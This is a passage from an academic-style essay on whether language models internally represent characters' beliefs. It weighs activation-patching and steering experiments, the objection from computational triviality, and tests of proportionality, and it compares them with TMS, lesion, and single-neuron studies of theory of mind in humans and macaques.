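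Linear maps gave more plausible results. In the 410-million-parameter model, they came close to a perfect match only late in training, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. They sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues say these results make them lean towards linear maps, but they have no principled argument for preferring them.

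### Rocks, programs and good explanations

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem in the 1980s and 1990s. A rock passes through a series of slightly different physical states as it warms in the sun. If someone labels the first state as the first step of a program, the second as the second step, and so on, then under that labelling the rock has run the program. Putnam and Searle used arguments of this kind to show that if any labelling is allowed, saying that something runs a program is trivial.

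David Chalmers replied that a program's states have parts that affect one another, and that a physical system runs the program only if its own parts affect one another in the same way and would do so with other inputs. Labelling the rock's states after the fact doesn't meet this requirement. But Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, point out that Sutter's theorem is a stronger triviality argument. The network in the theorem does respond to interventions as the algorithm predicts, and with unrestricted maps it still implements every algorithm for the task.

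They accept this and distinguish implementing an algorithm from being explained by it. On their account, whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps are allowed, and they are willing to allow any map. But a good explanation should also predict the system's behaviour in new cases, because researchers see only a sample of what it does. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs match, for example two shapes and two faces, by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the results. The child should also manage when arrows replace the faces. A map gives reason to expect this if it follows how the system itself works, but not if it is tailored to the original inputs.

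This makes the choice of maps partly empirical. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues, who used variables found with linear maps to help predict how models would handle altered versions of a task. Geiger's group knew of no variable in a pretrained language model that requires a nonlinear map, although small networks trained to repeat sequences have some. They expect the right class of maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and perhaps between tasks.

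The answer is convincing about explanation, but its notion of implementation is too permissive for the causal-role requirement. In an untrained Pythia model, the map supplies the ability the model lacks. A state that exists only under such a map can't produce the model's answers about David.

### Several explanations for one network

Keeping the maps simple doesn't guarantee a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports an exhaustive search of a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers tested two algorithms for this and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

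They also looked for parts of the network that could do the task alone and found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. As they widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches between algorithms and network rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks they trained had exactly one.

Some of this variety would be harmless for belief. If a model stores David's belief in two places and both help to produce the answer, both matches are correct. The variety is a problem when some of the competing algorithms compute a belief and others don't. In the CausalToM stories, for instance, a label for the second drink and a label for the second event predict the same swaps. Further tasks can narrow the choice. When the researchers trained a network to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions,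 up to about four. This is a reason to ask a model about Marta, the wine and what David will do, as well as what he believes. These networks are tiny, though, and nobody can do the same exhaustive search in a large language model.

### States the model never produces

Combining parts of two natural activations can create an activation that no story would produce. Suppose all the activations for one kind of story lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from an activation at (1, 0) and the second from one at (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that enough swaps of this kind will produce activations outside almost any region of natural activations, unless the region is a box aligned with the numbers being swapped. The paper also tests three common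 methods, including DAS. With all three, the altered activations differed more from natural ones than two samples of natural activations differed from each other.

Often this does no harm. If later layers respond only to whether a number is positive, changing it from 2 to 5 makes no difference. It does harm when an unnatural activation gives the expected answer by a different mechanism. The paper constructs an example with a circuit that has three units and outputs "A" if any of them becomes active. Natural A inputs activate the first or the second unit but never the third. Adding the average difference between A and B inputs to each of two B inputs changes both outputs to "A", as intended, but one changes only because the third unit has become active, which the outputs alone don't reveal. The steering vector that Bortoletto and colleagues used for false beliefs was also an average difference,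 so its success doesn't show that the model ordinarily gets such stories right in the same way.

An unnatural state can also cause problems that appear only later. In an extended version of the circuit, the same change produces "A" in one context but an unrelated third answer in another, which neither that context nor the original input would produce alone. Swapping David's belief might likewise give the expected answers to the questions researchers ask but disrupt answers to other questions.

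One remedy is to train DAS with a penalty that pulls each swapped activation towards the average of natural activations with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. On artificial data, alignments trained with the penalty alone also worked better on an unseen part of the task. Smaller divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

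The experiments on belief also have this problem. Even when Prakash and colleagues swap whole activations, the resulting state mixes two stories, and unnatural states probably explain why Steele and colleagues' router swap disrupted some Qwen answers that it should not have affected. Still, an unnatural state explains a garbled answer better than a specific one, and it is hard to see why it would have made Llama-3-70B answer "beer" so consistently.

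### Which checks answer which objection

Restricting researchers to linear maps answers most of the objection from Sutter's theorem. Like a linear probe, a linear map has little capacity to compute David's belief, so if it finds the result, the model probably did most of the computation. The restriction does not guard against dormant pathways, since the misleading direction in GPT-2 was linear.

Testing on held-out stories can show that a map has memorised its training examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested their nonlinear maps on names that hadn't appeared in training, IIA was low. Wu and colleagues raise a similar concern about memorisation in another experiment by Makelov and colleagues, which trained each direction on a single pair of facts. But a dormant pathway can also generalise. The direction in GPT-2's feed-forward block kept its effect on sentences with new names, objects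 and wording.

Random baselines come in two kinds. Swapping a random subspace of the same size, as Steele and colleagues did, shows that an arbitrary disturbance isn't enough to change the answer. It doesn't show how much a search could achieve in a model with nothing to find, so researchers also have to run the same search on an untrained copy of the model, or on one with some of its weights randomised. A high score there would have to come from the search or the map.

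Ablation is the usual way to deal with dormant pathways because it starts from an ordinary run, but it is less decisive than it seems because it can activate them too. Deleting the diagonal direction from the activation (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which changes the dormant number and pushes the model towards "fridge". If David watched, deleting it from (−1, 0) leaves (−0.5, 0.5) and pushes the model towards "garage". Both deletions push the model towards the wrong answer, although it does not ordinarily use that direction.

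When Steele and colleagues removed the router, answers also moved towards the wrong colour. Either a real router or a dormant direction could produce this pattern, so the result is weaker evidence than it seemed that the model ordinarily relies on those directions. A better test is to swap the whole activation at the last word of the question. If the model still answers with the colour Anna believes the cup to be, a dormant direction can't be the reason.

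## Whether the state is about belief or about the wording of the story

Something that has a meaning can cause an effect without its meaning making any difference. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske gives the example of a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The words she sings mean something, but the glass would break just the same if they meant something else or nothing at all. Similarly, a model's internal state might stand for Anna's belief that the cup is blue and cause the answer "blue", even though only the wording of the story matters to how it causes that answer.

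Dretske's own solution was that when an animal learns, a state that reliably indicates some condition gains control over behaviour because it indicates that condition. What the state indicates then helps to explain what the animal does. Training a language model is also a kind of learning, so one could ask which content made the state useful for predicting text. But in most text a character's belief agrees with the sentence about that character, so training would have rewarded a state for tracking either.

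How the model uses the state now is more informative. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, requires a system's operations on a state to be sensitive to what the state is about, not merely to its position in a statistical space. Researchers can test this wherever competing accounts of what the state is about predict different answers.

### Causes that fit their effects

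In "Mental Causation" (1992), Stephen Yablo proposed a standard for choosing between overlapping causes. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet tile. Describing the cause as "the tile was scarlet" is too specific, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson tile. "The tile was coloured" is too general, because the pigeon would have ignored a blue tile. "The tile was red" is proportional to the effect. Woodward later put the idea in terms of interventions, holding that a good description of a cause covers the changes that would alter the effect and leaves out those that would not.

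The router is the state that selects either Anna's colour or the real one. By the standard of proportionality, "the sentence contains the word *believes*" is too specific a description of it, because the router also works when the word is "reckons". "What Anna believes" may also be too specific, as "scarlet" is, if the same state selects the colour of a cup in a painting.

Researchers can also change a state by degrees. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) did this in transformers that model interacting agents, where probability theory determines the correct prediction for any given beliefs. The researchers replaced one agent's belief in the activations, fully or partly, and compared the model's predictions with the correct ones for the altered belief. They concluded that the model had learned how predictions depend on beliefs and had not just memorised cases. No formula gives the correct predictions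 for stories in English, so researchers have to base their tests on the stories themselves.

### One swap with five possible answers

The states found so far could represent at least three things: what Anna believes, the value in the clause about Anna, or the content that goes with the first-named character. A single swap could distinguish these possibilities. In the original story, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Dan paints it brown. Carol, who is holding a green pencil, sees only Ben. The question is what colour Dan thinks the cup is, and the right answer is "brown".

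In the donor story, Carol believes the cup is white and Eve believes it is black, and the question is about Carol. All three contents fit the donor run, because Carol comes first and her belief is in her own clause. Researchers then insert the state from the end of the donor question into the original run:

| What the inserted state carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | brown |
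| The donor story's colour | white |
| What Carol believes | red |
| The colour in the clause about Carol | green |
| The colour that goes with the first-named character | blue |

Neither Prakash and colleagues nor Steele and colleagues ran this test, but their experiments separate the contents in pairs.

Two experiments tested whether the state tracks order of mention or the clause about the character, and they gave different results. In Llama-3-70B, Prakash and colleagues' swap changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer". This fits order of mention, because a state that represented "the drink in Carla's clause" would have left the answer unchanged.

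The router that Steele and colleagues found behaves differently. Their donor text stated only one belief, so that belief came first. The original stories put the belief before or after the fact at random. If the swapped state had encoded "first", the swap would have produced the believed colour in about half of the stories, but it did so in all of them.

The "beer" result doesn't necessarily mean that the state in Llama-3-70B is about order. Order of mention may describe how the state represents something rather than what it represents. A cloakroom ticket numbered 2 stands for a particular coat, though at another theatre it would fetch someone else's. *The Lookback Mechanism* similarly describes the model's labels as identifiers that work like variables and do not name a position in the text. In an unaltered run, the label leads to the drink that Carla believes is in the cup.

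A test can separate a character's belief from the clause about her only if the belief comes from elsewhere in the story. The visibility swap that let Karen observe Max meets this condition. The model's new answer about Karen is "coffee", which appears in the clause about Max, the second character mentioned. Neither Karen's own clause nor the order of mention predicts that answer.

The stories in which Carol sees only one painter have the same structure, but in those stories Steele and colleagues changed the text, not an activation. In their router swaps, the text always stated the belief explicitly, so nobody knows whether the router would also select a belief that the model had to infer.

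These tests also don't rule out a more elaborate rule about wording, which is to report the value in the clause about whoever the character could see. To rule it out, researchers need stories in which people mishear, lie or find things out late. For *Beyond Belief Nesting*, researchers wrote such stories, with questions like where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is. To find out which parts of the story an answer depended on, they blocked attention from the question and answer to one paragraph at a time.

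When Gemma 4 31B or Qwen3-32B answered correctly, hiding the paragraph that determines the belief lowered the answer's probability by a factor of at least 100,000. Hiding the paragraphs relevant only to shorter versions of the question, such as what Amy herself thinks, lowered it by a factor of at most about 3. Correct answers therefore depended on the right event. But both models answered only 10% of nested-belief questions correctly when no shortcut could give the answer, compared with 64% for Gemma and 56% for Qwen when a shortcut could.

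When the models were asked what one person thinks another believes, most of their mistakes gave the second person's own belief. When a wrong answer would have been correct for a shorter version of the question, hiding the paragraph that answered the full question hardly affected that wrong answer. When they answer directly, these models often seem to match a name in the question to a passage, which works only when the passage happens to give the right belief.

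### Beliefs, paintings and the past

Steele and colleagues' companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, makes it harder to say that the router is about belief. In its stories, an object has one colour in reality and another in a context such as a painting, a character's belief, the past or a hypothetical situation. Steele and colleagues trained a subspace to control the reported colour in one kind of context, then used it unchanged in the others.

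In Qwen2.5-3B, the subspace changed between 81% and 85% of the answers in other contexts, whereas a random subspace of the same size changed about a third. The result was stronger in Pythia-2.8B and slightly weaker in Falcon3-3B. A subspace trained on the past also worked for the future, which the researchers had not included in the original set. Belief was not a special case, since in all three models subspaces carried over between beliefs and hypotheticals at least as well as between other kinds of context.

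If one router serves all these contexts, proportionality seems to favour "the value in the context the question asks about" over "what Anna believes". But the shared subspace may work like a radio dial, whose setting determines which station plays, with one setting for beliefs and another for paintings. There is some evidence of different settings, since in larger models the router for what somebody "used to believe" had no effect on questions about what they believe now, and vice versa.

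Steele and colleagues leave open whether the routers for two simple contexts, such as a belief and a painting, can be told apart. To test this, researchers could use a story in which a cup is red, Anna believes it is blue, and a painting shows it as green. They could then insert a belief state just before the model completes "The cup is". An answer of "blue" would mean that the state selects beliefs, while a mixture of "blue" and "green" would mean that it selects anything other than the facts.

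The models in the main experiment were also small. Qwen2.5-3B was among those that could not reliably infer what a character believed from what she saw, so it may lack any belief-specific mechanism that larger models have. But the shared storage for colours also appears in the larger Qwen2.5-14B, where a subspace trained on inferred beliefs almost completely controlled the colours that the model had to infer about a painting.

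These stories also don't test a well-known difference between belief and other contexts. Suppose Anna believes that a masked man is a thief, and the man is her brother, though she doesn't know it. It doesn't follow that she believes her brother is a thief. But if the masked man was in the garden yesterday, then her brother was in the garden yesterday. Filing statements under headings wouldn't by itself lead a model to treat the two cases differently. If the same router handled both cases correctly, it would have to be sensitive to something particular to belief.

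A head that Wang and colleagues disabled in Pythia-1B looks more specific to belief. Without it, accuracy on attributed beliefs fell sharply, but the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose only from 7.96 to 8.05. This suggests that the head is specialised, although the main test compared beliefs with facts, not with paintings or the past. In the companion paper, the overlap in the machinery used for these contexts was greatest in a model from the same Pythia family, so the head may be used for all of them.

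### Roles and fillers

A swap might work because activations store what fills each role in a sentence. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, test the idea that a network represents a role and its filler as two lists of numbers, multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, and adds up the results for all the pairs:

activation ≈ *W*(*f*<sub>1</sub> ⊗ *r*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> ⊗ *r*<sub>2</sub> + …) + *b*

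Here each *f* is a filler and each *r* is its role, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, and *W* and *b* fit the result to the network's activations. For the cup, let blue be (1, 2) and red be (3, 1). Let the role "what Anna believes" be (1, 0) and the role "what is true" be (0, 1). The sum is then a small grid:

| | What Anna believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| First number of the colour | 1 | 3 |
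| Second number of the colour | 2 | 1 |

Multiplying this grid by (1, 0) gives (1, 2), which represents blue. Replacing the first column changes Anna's belief but not the fact. Like the slot and the router, the grid keeps the colour separate from the context in which the model reads it.

Zhang and McCoy tested this on sentences such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which a model should complete with "linguist". They calculated how the activation should change if "linguist" replaced "actor" as the subject, instead of taking activations from a donor run. In three models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, the calculated swaps had almost exactly the same effects as real ones across layers and word positions, with correlations of 0.9998 or higher.

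This is good evidence that patching can work by replacing a filler in a role, at least for short sentences, but it doesn't identify the role. Zhang and McCoy called it "subject", but in their template the subject is always the person who acts, so "the one who does the seeing" would fit equally well. The same difficulty arises for belief, where the role could be "what Anna believes" or "the colour in Anna's clause". Zhang and McCoy's method could help resolve this if researchers fitted one set of roles based on belief and another based on wording, then compared their predictions for swaps in stories like the one with Carol's pencil.

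### The argument about chimpanzees

Researchers who study chimpanzees have had a similar dispute. In some experiments, low-ranking chimpanzees went for food that a dominant chimpanzee could not see and avoided food that it could see. This suggests that chimpanzees understand what others see. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk objected in "Chimpanzee Minds: Suspiciously Human?" (2003) that a chimpanzee could follow a rule about behaviour, such as avoiding food that a dominant animal has been facing. A chimpanzee can judge what others see only from visible cues, so a rule that uses those cues will predict the same choices. Similarly, a language model can judge what Anna believes only from the words of the story, so a rule about those words will predict the same answers.

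Andrew Whiten had suggested a way to tell the two apart in "When Does Smart Behaviour-Reading Become Mind-Reading?" (1996). Suppose there are five signs that David missed the move, such as being asleep or out of the house, and five things to predict about him, such as where he will look and what he will tell a guest. Linking each sign directly to each prediction would take 5 × 5 = 25 links. If every sign feeds into one inner state, and every prediction comes from that state, 5 + 5 = 10 links are enough. Whiten called such a state an intervening variable, and argued that an animal with one is doing something closer to reading minds than to following rules.

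The argument about chimpanzees depended largely on which explanation was simpler. In a language model, researchers can look for the intervening variable itself by changing one state. If every prediction about David changes to match, the model has such a variable. If only one prediction changes, the model may have separate rules.

The evidence so far is mixed. Stated and inferred beliefs reach the same slot, as we would expect from an intervening variable, but so do facts. In the sorting task, changing the reported colour did not reliably change the sorting. This counts against a single variable for the colour, though DAS may have found only the part of a larger state that matters for reports. Swapping the whole activation at the colour word and then asking for both the report and the sorting decision would be a fairer test.

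An intervening variable might also represent something other than belief. A variable for whether David was facing the wine when it moved could link many signs to many predictions without representing what he thinks. Telling the two apart requires a story in which David's belief doesn't match what he saw, for instance because Marta lied to him on the phone.

Povinelli and Vonk proposed letting chimpanzees try on two visors that look different from outside, one see-through and one opaque, and then testing whether they beg from a person who can see them. The chimpanzees would have no earlier experience of how people behave in each visor, so they could not rely on a rule learned from that experience. A similar test for a language model could use a story that explains that goggles with a star are opaque, and later mentions only that Carol was wearing the ones with the star. Researchers could then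 check whether this unfamiliar cue changes the same internal state as "Carol did not see Ben", and whether swapping that state changes the model's answer.

### General bookkeeping

Even if the labels, slot and router turn out to be a general mechanism for storing values under headings and retrieving them, that mechanism may be how a model attributes beliefs. Keeping Anna's view separate from the facts requires storing both and retrieving the right one, and there is no obvious reason to have a separate mechanism for what a painting shows. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier gave a similar account of human language, in which speakers build "mental spaces" in the same way for beliefs, pictures, past times and hypotheticals.

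An accountant can record debts and rents in one ledger by the same method, and an entry under "debts" is still about a debt. Someone made the entry because money was borrowed, and the entry leads to a demand for repayment. Similarly, an entry under Anna's name is about her belief if it depends on what she has seen and heard and leads to predictions of what she will say and do.

The model may also be doing only bookkeeping, recording which colour goes with which character. Beliefs come from evidence, combine with what a person wants, and lead to action. The colour of a cup in a painting has none of these connections. If the model's entry for Anna also lacks them, "the colour filed under Anna" predicts everything that "Anna's belief" predicts, and proportionality gives no reason to mention belief. Prakash and colleagues' prompts include a rule about how beliefs are formed, which strengthens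 this case because the model may only be applying that rule.

Which account is right depends more on what the entry is connected to than on the format in which the model stores it. The connection to evidence is reasonably well supported, because inferred beliefs depended on what Carol saw and stated ones hardly did, and a simple filing rule would not obviously treat the two so differently. There is very little evidence about the connection to action, so the case for calling these states beliefs about beliefs is still incomplete.

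### The range of answers

The sixth condition for a causal role is that the same state should drive several kinds of answer, including both what a character believes and what the character will do. Neither Prakash and colleagues nor Steele and colleagues tested predictions of what a character will do, and their stories come from a handful of templates. *Beyond Belief Nesting* has more variety, with 100 different interactions written both as narratives and as dialogues, but its questions are also only about what someone believes.

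*Mental Spaces* distinguishes reporting what a character believes from using a value to work out what happens in the story. If Anna thinks a red cup is blue, whether it matches a red saucer depends on its real colour, but whether she will choose it for a blue table setting depends on her belief. A state about her belief should affect only the prediction about her choice. Researchers could also let the model continue the story after a swap and check whether Anna behaves accordingly for several sentences.

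The answer format also affects what an intervention can show. *Beyond Belief Nesting* asked the same questions with and without a list of seven options. With the list, hiding the paragraph that determined the belief affected correct answers much less, which suggests that the models partly answered by eliminating options. The closed model Claude Opus 5.5 was 34% correct without the list and 92% correct with it.

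All the interventions also use models with downloadable weights, although these now include recent ones like Gemma 4 31B.

### Models that write out their reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes them much more accurate on the hardest stories. In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, four leading models averaged 20% on questions with four nested beliefs when they answered directly, and about 60% with extended reasoning. The researchers switched this reasoning off in Gemma and Qwen3 for the experiments on internal states, so those results apply to direct answering, the less accurate method.

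Reasoning doesn't always help. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models tended to fail theory-of-mind questions when they reasoned longer, and that they matched their answers to the answer options instead of working out a solution. Questions without options remove that shortcut, which may partly explain the different result.

Once a model has written "Anna didn't see the move, so she thinks the ball is in the basket", that sentence becomes part of the text it reads. The belief it inferred is now stated there, so the model may only need to copy it to give the final answer. The sentence itself may now be the state that represents Anna's belief, and anyone can edit it.

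Edits to a model's written reasoning can affect its answers in other tasks. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the written reasoning of three models and found, over 45,000 samples, that the hints reliably changed their answers. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses a stricter test, where each edit has a known target answer, as in the best swap experiments on belief.

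Activations during reasoning are harder to interpret. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) changed a model's prompt, then patched activations at selected words to see how much of the prompt's effect they carried. Even patching at the best combination of words recovered only 16% of the effect in one model and 19% in another. Other routes, including the words the model writes, presumably carry the rest.

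*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) comes closest to the question of belief, although it studies an agent's view of its own task, not of what someone else thinks. A probe could read the state of the task from the model's activations, but corrections to the agent's reported beliefs rarely coincided with changes in its chosen action. Replacing the beginning of its reasoning, or inserting a single suggestion, strongly shifted its preferred action. If models treat other people's beliefs in the same way, a state that a probe reads easily may have little influence on the final answer.

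Reasoning may also help with the problem of misrepresentation, because it can show whether a model treats its own state as mistaken. De Haan and colleagues describe a model that gave a wrong answer, then corrected it when they asked for its reasoning. If researchers could find a state for the character's belief that changed at the moment of correction, they would have a reason internal to the model for calling the earlier state an error.

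To test attributed beliefs in a reasoning model, researchers could compare two interventions on the story about Anna and the ball. They could change "basket" to "drawer" in the model's written reasoning, or leave the reasoning unchanged and swap the activations over the original story. If only the edit changes the answer, the state formed during the story could still have contributed by producing the sentence that was edited. To test this, researchers would have to swap the activations before the model writes that sentence.

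## The same kind of evidence in humans and monkeys

Almost everyone accepts that people attribute beliefs to one another, so brain research suggests how much evidence to require for a language model. If nobody has found a state in the human brain that meets all six conditions for a causal role, then requiring all six for a model sets a higher standard than the evidence about people meets. Neuroscientists have disrupted the relevant brain regions with magnetic pulses, electric currents and drugs, and have studied patients with damage to them. They have also recorded from single neurons without intervening on them.

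### Moral judgment under magnetic stimulation

Suppose Grace stirs a white powder into a friend's coffee, believing it is poison. It is sugar, and the friend is fine. People usually condemn Grace anyway because of what she believed. In 2010, Liane Young and colleagues tested whether such judgments depend on the right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the right ear that is active when people think about what others think. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which magnetic pulses from a coil held against the head briefly disrupt the tissue underneath. Participants rated actions on a seven-point scale from forbidden to permissible.

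The samples were small, with eight people in one experiment and twelve in the other, as Rettner reports in *Morality Altered by Brain Stimulation*. In both experiments, participants whose right junction was stimulated judged failed attempts to do harm as more permissible and harmful accidents as more forbidden, so they gave less weight to beliefs and more to outcomes. Stimulating a nearby region left judgments nearly identical to those of people who received no pulses, according to MIT News, so the procedure alone doesn't explain the effect. Rebecca Saxe, one of the researchers, said that the stimulation biased people's moral judgments but didn't completely reverse them.

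These ratings measure how much Grace's belief influenced the judgment, not whether participants knew what she believed. Participants might have lost track of her belief, or kept track of it but given it less weight.

Later studies used weak electric currents instead of magnetic pulses. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, stimulated both sides of the head. According to the review *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, current in one direction reduced blame for attempted harms, and current in the other direction increased blame for successful ones. In *Increasing the role of belief information in moral judgments*, Massaro, Durieux and colleagues (2015) found that stimulating the right temporoparietal junction increased the influence of beliefs on moral judgments. Researchers can therefore increase as well as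 reduce this influence, much as they can by steering a model. But Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, point out that stimulation sometimes mainly affects judgments of attempted harms and sometimes mainly those of accidents.

### Patients who lose track of others' beliefs

Studies of patients with brain damage provide a more direct test, because researchers can give the patients tasks about beliefs instead of moral judgments. *Left temporoparietal junction is necessary for representing someone else's belief* (Samson, Apperly and Chiavarino, 2004) described three patients whose damage included that region. All three had difficulty reasoning about another person's belief, even when the task made it easier to set aside their own knowledge.

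A stroke patient with damage to the right prefrontal and temporal areas had a different problem, doing well on the easier kind of task but having striking difficulty when the task required suppressing knowledge of the truth. Working out what David thinks and holding back one's own knowledge of where the wine is therefore seem to depend partly on different brain areas. The exact boundaries of these areas are uncertain because there were so few patients and no experimenter chose where the damage occurred.

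### Silencing part of a monkey's brain

In monkeys, researchers can choose much more precisely which cells to affect. In *Macaques Exhibit Implicit Gaze Bias Anticipating Others' False-Belief-Driven Actions* (2020), Hayashi, Akikawa and colleagues showed films to eight untreated macaques. In one film, a man sees a toy go into one of two boxes and then disappears behind a curtain. While he is away, the toy moves to the other box, and then somebody takes it away. When the man returned, the monkeys tended to look first at the box where he had last seen the toy, and they looked at it for longer. Both boxes were empty, so the toy could not have attracted their gaze.

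The researchers then tested whether this bias depended on the medial prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the middle of the forehead. They injected five monkeys with a virus that made neurons there produce an artificial receptor, then gave them a drug that acts on this receptor to temporarily reduce the neurons' activity. Each monkey watched six films while this activity was reduced. For comparison, the researchers gave the drug to monkeys without the receptor, and salt water to monkeys with it.

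The table gives each result's p-value, the probability of getting a result at least that strong if there were no real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Test | First look | Looking time |
|---|---|---|
| Bias with the region silenced | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Bias with the drug but no receptor | 0.0025 | 0.027 |
| Bias with the receptor but no drug | 0.0016 | 0.040 |
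| Difference between silencing and the drug without the receptor, in four monkeys | 0.036 | 0.19 |
| Difference between silencing and all control conditions | 0.051 | 0.15 |

In the first three rows, the bias was undetectable only when the monkeys had both the receptor and the drug. With both, they still followed moving objects and looked at places where something was hidden, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. But a significant bias in one condition and a non-significant one in another don't establish that the conditions differ. The last two rows report direct tests of that difference, which give borderline evidence for first looks and none for looking time.

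The choice of films is another limitation. In every film that the silenced monkeys saw, the man should expect the toy in the box where it was first hidden. Some untreated monkeys saw other films, in which the man watched the toy move to the second box and so should expect it there. Their first looks favoured that box (p = 0.049). The silenced monkeys did not see those films, so silencing might have removed only a preference for the first hiding place. It might also have removed a rule that people search where they last saw something, the kind of explanation that divided researchers over chimpanzees. Even the behaviour is in some doubt, since *Dedicated Representation of Others in the Macaque Frontal Cortex* describes earlier experiments that found no sign that macaques attribute false beliefs. Hayashi and colleagues cautiously call what they observed "attribution-like".

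### Decoding beliefs from single neurons

The most detailed human evidence comes from recordings of single neurons. In *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021) recorded 212 neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex of eleven people as they listened to short stories. In one story, the listener and Tom see a jar on a table, Tom leaves, and the listener moves the jar to a cupboard. In another version, the listener opens the jar but leaves it in place, so Tom's belief stays true. The question in both versions is where Tom thinks the jar is. Activity in 49 of the neurons distinguished false beliefs from true ones, with a combined accuracy of 78% (chance is 50%).

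The controls are better than those in many probing experiments on models. In one, Tom leaves but watches through a window as the jar is moved, so his belief about its location is true. The neurons distinguished these stories from the false-belief ones with 77% accuracy, so they weren't just responding to the move. The same neurons were at chance at distinguishing whether a physical record, such as a photograph, was out of date. They were also at chance for participants' own imagined false beliefs, which the researchers tested in four additional people.

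The neurons gave less precise information about the content of a belief. Jamali and colleagues sorted the items in the stories into six groups, such as containers, foods and animals, and could tell one group from the others with 64% accuracy, where guessing again gives 50%. Telling groups of items apart at this accuracy is far from identifying a specific belief, such as Tom's belief that the jar is on the table.

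True and false beliefs could also be decoded more accurately from the neurons when participants answered correctly (72%) than when they answered incorrectly (56%). Prakash and colleagues had no comparable result for Llama-3-70B because they left out the questions it got wrong. We would expect this difference in accuracy if the neurons helped to produce the answers, but it could also arise if they had no influence, because someone who misunderstood the story would have different activity and give a wrong answer. Average activity was the same for right and wrong answers, which is evidence against a general lapse of attention but not against a misunderstanding. Only an intervention could show whether the neurons influence the answers, and Jamali and colleagues describe them as candidates that could support theory of mind.

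### How precise the interventions are

Stimulation, lesions and silencing provide evidence for condition 1, that changing the state changes the answer, as long as "the state" can mean the activity of a whole region. Hayashi's monkeys kept other abilities, which also supports a rough version of condition 5, that other answers stay the same. But none of these interventions replaced one belief with another. Disrupting the right temporoparietal junction might make people care less that Grace thought the powder was poison, but it could not make them conclude that she thought it was salt.

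Swaps in language models routinely meet condition 2, that the answer changes to the one the new content predicts. Prakash and colleagues predicted that Llama-3-70B would switch from "coffee" to "beer", and Steele and colleagues predicted which colour a model would report after they changed the router. The equivalent in a person would be an intervention that made someone say that Tom thinks the jar is in the drawer, when the jar had only ever been on the table and in the cupboard.

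Such an experiment is possible in principle on a brain. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome stimulated small groups of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex that respond to motion in a particular direction, and the monkeys' judgments of motion shifted towards that direction. They could target these groups because neighbouring neurons there respond most strongly to similar directions. Researchers have no comparable map of the neurons that represent other people's beliefs.

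So no one has established that the brain meets the causal-role requirement as the six conditions define it. That doesn't make the requirement unreasonable. Representationalists think that human brains do meet it, and the evidence is lacking because brains are hard to manipulate. Researchers can change a model's activations however they want, so it is reasonable to expect more evidence about models.

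### What people do with the beliefs they attribute

If Anna sees that David missed the wine being moved, she can say that he thinks it is still in the garage, glance at the garage door as he comes in, excuse him for being slow, and call out to save him the walk. Psychologists have developed tests for most of these responses. The review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* groups them into tests that ask where someone thinks an object is, tests that require an action (such as fetching something or helping to open a box), and tests that measure gaze. Gaze tests are the least reliable, because attempts to repeat some of the early results with children failed.

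In *Mindreading by body*, adults who watched another person in false-belief scenes shifted their balance differently depending on what that person believed. The researchers suggest that this might happen without any reasoning about beliefs as such. If so, people may track beliefs in more than one way, and the process that affects balance may differ from the one that produces speech.

Brain imaging gives some support to the idea that people use a shared system to track beliefs spontaneously and to reason about them deliberately. *Are All Beliefs Equal?* (Kovács, Kühn and colleagues, 2014) found that spontaneous belief tracking recruits the right temporoparietal junction and the medial prefrontal cortex, which are also active during deliberate reasoning about beliefs. But the same region can hold different states, and brain damage can impair spontaneous tracking while sparing deliberate reasoning.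 *Impaired spontaneous belief inference following acquired damage* (Biervoye, Dricot and colleagues, 2016) reported two patients who failed to take another person's belief into account unless explicitly told to say what that person thought or would do. Their lesions overlapped almost exclusively in the rear part of the left temporoparietal junction.

So nobody has shown that a state in the human brain meets condition 6, which requires the same state to drive several kinds of answer. But people do use the beliefs they attribute to others when they speak, judge and act, and these uses usually agree. In language models, the interventions have tested almost only reports of what a character believes. Models can act on what others think, as GPT-5 did when it adjusted to its opponents in Sohail and colleagues' game, but no experiment has traced such a choice to the state that controls the model's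 reports.

### Are doubts about models also doubts about brains?

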